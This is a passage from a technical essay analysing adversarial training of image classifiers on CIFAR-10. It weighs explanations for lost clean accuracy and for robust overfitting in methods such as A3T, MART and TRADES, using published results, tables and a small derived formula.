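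For this network, the lost clean accuracy is overfitting in the ordinary sense, and Kurakin and colleagues' underfitting explanation does not apply. Schmidt and colleagues also describe a wide network that fits the attacked training set completely but reaches only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. If A3T's networks also fit all their training images, its gain in clean accuracy reflects a real reduction in overfitting. But not every adversarially trained network fits all its training images. Singla and colleagues' SiLU network, for example, did not.

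Raghunathan and colleagues' own explanation doesn't involve misclassified samples. They construct a problem in which a model predicts one number from another. Most inputs are whole numbers, and each has slightly perturbed versions with the same correct output, so the correct function looks like a staircase. Standard training uses mostly whole numbers and fits a straight line, which is nearly right. Adversarial training also requires the function to be flat around every training point. The resulting staircase fits new inputs badly with 40 training points, but comes close to the correct function with 25,000, because the training set then covers all the common inputs.

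In their experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, the difference in clean test error between adversarial and standard training also shrank as the networks trained on more images. Adversarial training can therefore overfit simply because staying stable around every sample requires a more complicated function. Attacks on misclassified samples might add to the overfitting, but the loss of clean accuracy is not evidence that they do.

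### How much robustness the gain costs

A3T appears to do more than trade robustness for clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 2.9 points higher than that of the best-matched plain model, while robust accuracy differs by only 0.5 points. In TRADES, lowering the penalty weight from 6 to 1 reduced AutoAttack accuracy by about 1.2 points for each point of clean accuracy gained. At that rate, a 2.9-point gain would lower robust accuracy by about 3.5 points.

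This counts against the simplest version of the easier-task explanation, although the models come from different groups and TRADES may trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy at a different rate from plain adversarial training. A3T used a weight decay (the strength of the penalty on large weights) of 0.0002, which may even have limited its robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared several weight decay values on the same architecture. In the runs with small values, it lowered the learning rate early to avoid overfitting. Values of 0.0001 and 0.0002 gave the same clean accuracy as 0.0005 but lower robust accuracy.

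However, training on easier samples does not necessarily reduce robustness much. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) addresses the clean accuracy lost by methods that reduce robust overfitting. Adding a loss term on clean images recovered clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Adding helper samples perturbed to lie near the decision boundary also raised clean accuracy, and reduced robustness less. A3T often moves misclassified samples towards the boundary too, so its small loss of robustness does not rule out that it works by making training easier.

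### The control in the preprint

In a preprint test that bears directly on this question, Altinisik and colleagues found that generalisation did not improve when the perturbed copies of misclassified samples kept about the same loss as the originals. They give no figures and do not name the dataset, and the journal version omits the test.

If the result holds, it is evidence against the claim that attacks on misclassified samples cause overfitting. A sample that keeps its original loss has not moved deeper into the wrong class, at least in the two-class linear case. If that movement caused overfitting, preventing it should have improved clean accuracy, but accuracy improved only when training made the samples easier than the originals.

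The easier-task explanation fits this better, but not perfectly. A sample with its original loss is still easier than an attacked one, so training on it should have brought at least a small gain, though without figures a small gain is hard to distinguish from none.

Altinisik and colleagues' argument about neighbouring samples of the opposing class could explain the result. If a misclassified sample distorts the boundary even when unperturbed, stopping the attack on it won't remove the distortion. But the problem would then come from the sample and its neighbours rather than the attack, which makes the argument similar to the memorisation account.

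Wang and colleagues' experiment adds to the doubt, since leaving misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced their network's robust accuracy. Although the two tests used different set-ups, together they suggest that merely stopping these attacks reduces robustness and does not improve clean accuracy.

Later papers nevertheless repeat the claim. In *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*, Park et al. (2024) write that generating adversarial examples from misclassified images can worsen overfitting. They present MMA and MART as responses to this, although MART still attacks those images at the full budget. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) instead cites MART for the finding that misclassified samples are important to robustness, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues found.

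### Hard samples can help clean accuracy

If hard samples lower clean accuracy by distorting the decision boundary, removing them should raise clean accuracy. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed either the hardest or the easiest 10,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set, ranked by how often the model got them wrong during training. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

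| Images removed | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest images lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points. Those images therefore helped clean accuracy even though plain adversarial training attacked them. This suggests that A3T may also raise clean accuracy by making misclassified images easier, so that the network can learn more from them. The evidence is indirect, because hard images and misclassified images only partly overlap.

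Lee and colleagues also offer a theory of why hard samples reduce robustness. In their model, normal samples have a feature that survives attacks, while hard samples instead have a feature that the network can only memorise. They claim that adding hard samples to training lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test samples. However, this effect disappears in their formulas when the classifier's bias (a constant added to its score) is zero, the natural value for two symmetrical classes. The formulas also omit attacks on the memorised feature.

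Including those attacks gives a simpler result, which is a new calculation. Let m be the number of normal training samples, n the number of hard ones, and η the average size of the robust feature. With a bias of zero, accuracy on normal test samples is

$$\text{clean} = F(\eta), \qquad \text{robust} = F\left(\eta - \varepsilon\left(1+\frac{n}{m}\right)\right)$$

where F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For η = 2 and ε = 1, clean accuracy is 97.7% however many hard samples there are. Robust accuracy is 84.1% without hard samples and 77.3% when they make up a fifth of the training set. The attacker uses the weight that the model has put on the memorised feature, which is zero in normal samples until an attack changes it. Memorising hard samples can therefore reduce robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy, as happens in robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

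### The fall from the best to the last checkpoint

A3T's published scores give some information about robust overfitting. The table shows the percentage robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under twenty-step PGD, and how many percentage points it falls from the best checkpoint to the last.

| Method | Best | Last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.68 | 49.31 | 3.37 |
| MART with ordinary cross-entropy | 56.27 | 52.22 | 4.05 |
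| A3T | 54.59 | 52.39 | 2.20 |

A3T's fall is about a third smaller than plain adversarial training's. Attacks on misclassified samples may therefore contribute to robust overfitting, but the comparison is weak. The scores for plain training match those in Wang and colleagues' paper, and each method has only one reported result. In that paper, MART fell by 1.2 points with its boosted cross-entropy. This differs from the 4.05-point fall in the table by more than A3T's fall differs from plain training's, so the training loss or other details of the set-up can matter more than A3T does.

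A smaller fall does not always mean a better final model, either. MART fell further than A3T but ended within 0.2 points of it.

A3T's 100-epoch training schedule may also hide part of the decline. Rice and colleagues found that the same schedule with TRADES did not show the full extent of robust overfitting, because the networks had not finished converging. On a ResNet-18, they saw no decline. A3T's low weight decay has the opposite effect, since *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that smaller values make overfitting more likely.

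Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge that A3T still suffers from robust overfitting and conclude that the treatment of misclassified samples is not its main cause. They add that robust accuracy falls further with MART, but this is poor support for their conclusion because MART still attacks misclassified samples. A3T's decline is better evidence because A3T replaces those attacks.

Higher clean accuracy would not show that robust overfitting had decreased. In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, clean accuracy rose by 0.5 points while robust accuracy fell. The A3T paper gives only one clean score per method, so the choice of checkpoint could account for part of A3T's 1.7-point gain in clean accuracy.

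### How many misclassified samples remain

Late in training, A3T can directly affect the model only through the samples it still misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting usually begins after the first learning rate drop, when the network is also correcting many of its remaining training errors. The table lists estimates of how many errors are left.

| Network | Stage | Clean training accuracy | Misclassified images |
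|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, eight layers | Before the retraining experiment | 87% | About 6,500 of 50,000 |
| Rice and colleagues, wide network | Best robust checkpoint | Probably at least 86% | At most about 7,000 of 50,000 |
| Singla and colleagues, ReLU | End of training | 98.9% | About 500 of 45,000 |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | End of training | 100% | At most 250 of 50,000, allowing for rounding |

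The estimate for Rice and colleagues' network assumes that the network classified clean training images at least as accurately as clean test images, on which it scored 86.1%. Up to about 14% of the training images may thus be misclassified when robust overfitting begins, and often 1% or fewer by the end. A3T's networks may have misclassified more at the end, because they trained for only 25 epochs after the first drop.

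Most of A3T's effect on the training data probably comes before the learning rate drops. Suppose the model misclassifies 15% of 50,000 images in each of the first 75 epochs and 5% in each of the last 25. A3T would then change the target of 625,000 attacks, 90% of them before the drop. Real counts would be easy to collect. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* sorts the training images into five groups at every epoch, according to whether the model labels the clean version correctly and how the attack affects the prediction.

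Misclassified samples may still be harmful even as their number shrinks. When Lee and colleagues followed the 10,000 hardest images, robust training accuracy on them began to rise at the learning rate drop, just as robust test accuracy began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the easiest images barely changed. In another test, a network trained without the 5,000 hardest images labelled none of them correctly under attack, while a network trained on them reached up to 100%. The second network had memorised these images instead of learning features that generalise to similar ones.

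The harm may therefore come when the network finally fits samples it used to get wrong. Yu and colleagues similarly found that samples whose loss became small only after the learning rate drop caused most of the harm. A3T does little to prevent this, because it treats a sample the same way as plain adversarial training once the model labels the clean version correctly.
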